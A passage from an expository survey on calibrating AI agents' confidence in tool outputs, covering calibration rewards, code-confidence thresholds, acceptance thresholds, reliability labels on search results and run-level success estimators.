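$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, a model still earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. With both weights set to 1, a model that has a 70 percent chance of being right can expect 1.19 if it states 70 percent, 1.15 if it states 50 percent and 1.10 if it claims to be certain. A model that honestly states its chance $p$ now earns $p+p^2$ on average, so raising that chance from zero to 10 percent adds 0.11 to its expected reward instead of 0.01.

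This reward improved calibration without a large loss of accuracy. On a set of factual questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had not trained on, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 61 to 19 percentage points, while accuracy rose from 34.8 to 36.6 percent. The improvement carried over to live web search but was much weaker on hard maths with code, where the gap for AIME 2024 problems fell only from 69 to 57 points.

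All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results may not hold for larger models or long reports. An agent also can't tell which tool to doubt from its confidence in the final answer alone. If it is 60 percent sure of the cost of a trip, it still has to work out whether the hotel price or the flight price is less reliable.

### Confidence in the input

Xu and colleagues, who found that maths models often ignore correct results from their own programs, tried to fix this with a rule for when to trust the output. As a model writes code, it gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The rule takes the highest probability at each of the $n$ positions in the program and combines them as a geometric mean:

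$$\mathcal{C}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max p(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ is at least 0.96, software inserts a sentence instructing the model to trust the program's output. Otherwise, the inserted sentence instructs the model to improve the code or rethink its approach. The rule needs no training, and any threshold between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about as well.

Across eight models and five sets of maths problems, the rule raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The largest gain, for ReTool-32B, came mostly from two small sets, where the model solved about four more problems out of 30 and five more out of 40. Always trusting the output lowered accuracy, so the gains didn't come simply from telling models to defer to it.

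The score measures the agent's confidence in its input to the tool, not the tool's reliability. Xu and colleagues found that the score rose with the quality of the reasoning before the code, as judged by a separate grading model. In the experiment where Yang and colleagues altered every number a code runner returned, a model could write a correct program with great confidence and still receive a wrong result, which it would believe if it followed the rule.

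The average can also hide low confidence in a token that matters. In a program of 100 tokens, if 99 have a probability of 0.99 and the one that chooses between a plus and a minus sign has 0.80, the average is still 0.988.

An agent's confidence in its input is useful alongside a record of the tool's reliability. Suppose the input is code that the agent wrote. If the code is correct with probability 0.90, and the tool handles correct code properly 99 percent of the time, the probability that both work is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Keeping the two numbers separate helps the agent decide what to do next. Here it should reread its code, because the code is ten times as likely to be at fault as the tool. If the input were reliable and the tool doubtful, it should try another tool.

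Other methods read a model's internal activations to judge whether a tool call is correct. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes an estimator that decodes a draft of the call from each layer of the model and compares it with the final version. The idea is that a call that forms gradually across the layers deserves more trust than one that appears suddenly in the last layer. Like the score for code, this score measures confidence in the request, so it would not detect an outdated hotel price returned by the tool.

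How much confidence an agent should demand depends on what is at stake. In Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, the threshold follows from two quantities: $U_{ct}$, the benefit of accepting a right output instead of rejecting it, and $U_{ca}$, the benefit of rejecting a wrong output instead of accepting it. The agent should accept when its confidence exceeds

$$\tau=\frac{U_{ca}}{U_{ct}+U_{ca}}$$

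If rejecting a wrong payment saves €90 and accepting a right one gains €10, the agent should be more than 90 percent sure before it accepts.

Subramani and colleagues also explain why good calibration isn't enough. If a tool is right half the time, an agent that always states 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which returns to reject. An agent that states 75 percent for every right return and 25 percent for every wrong one has an average calibration error of 25 points, but it makes no mistakes if it rejects every return it rates below 50 percent.

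### Do agents act on a stated reliability?

An agent can also get a reliability estimate from the tool's provider. Yang and colleagues attached labels to plausible but wrong search results and told six models to consider the labels when choosing information.

| Label on the wrong results | Mean adoption rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4 |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5 |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8 |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7 |
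| Reliability "Low" | 70.3 |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9 |

A stated reliability of 0.10 reduced adoption by only 3.9 points. Much of that came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate fell from 81.4 to 68.6 percent. A label of 0.95 also lowered its rate, to 72.5 percent, so it seems to have reacted more to the presence of a label or the instruction than to the number. Across the six models, changing the label from 0.95 to 0.10 lowered adoption by 2.2 points.

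These six models answered about 53 percent of the questions correctly without a search engine. When such a model disagrees with a tool that is 95 percent reliable, the formula for disagreements gives a 0.90 probability that the tool is right. If the tool is only 10 percent reliable, the probability falls to 0.05. An agent that treated the labels as probabilities would have gone from nearly always accepting the search result to almost never accepting it.

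The models may not have interpreted "0.10" as the chance that the result was correct. On questions they couldn't answer, they had no alternative answer to give, though they could still have responded "I don't know". Words worked a little better than numbers, and all six models adopted fewer errors with "Low" than with "High". Labels that named the source made hardly any difference, with adoption at 72.4 percent for Wikipedia, 72.2 percent for Reuters and 72.0 percent for Reddit.

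Developers who have good estimates of a tool's reliability therefore shouldn't rely on the model to apply them. Ordinary software can instead compare the estimate with a threshold and run a check or withhold the answer, much as the controller for coding agents determines when to run the full test.

### Confidence in a whole run

An agent's final answer can depend on dozens of steps, and its confidence at the last step may not reflect earlier problems. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimate the chance that a whole run has succeeded in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. They collect the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens throughout the run and reduce them to 48 features. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, how the run begins and ends, and how long it is. A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability of success.

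The model is simple because labelled data is scarce, as each example requires a complete run and a judgement of its answer. With 100 to 400 examples, the simple model gave more accurate and more stable estimates than neural networks.

On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 45 points when agents stated their own confidence and 10 points with this method. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the gap fell from 66 points to 3, but the method's ability to tell successful runs from failed ones barely improved, from 0.61 to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Most of the gain on this exam probably came from learning that agents usually fail it, which is close to stating the average success rate for every run.

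An estimator trained on one kind of task could be badly wrong on another. One trained on simple factual questions worked well on questions with linked facts, but its gap on the graduate-level science questions was 30 points, three times that of an estimator trained on those questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general estimator on seven sets of tasks and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants that was not in its training data. Its gap was 12 points, slightly smaller than the 14 points of an estimator trained on GAIA, but it was worse at telling successes from failures (0.65 compared with 0.69).

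An orchestrator could use such an estimate to decide whether to accept a sub-agent's report. The estimate would be more specific than the sub-agent's average record because it describes the run that produced the report. But it is based on the probabilities the sub-agent assigned to its own words and doesn't check what the tools returned. A sub-agent that copies an outdated hotel price could look just as confident as one that copies the right price.
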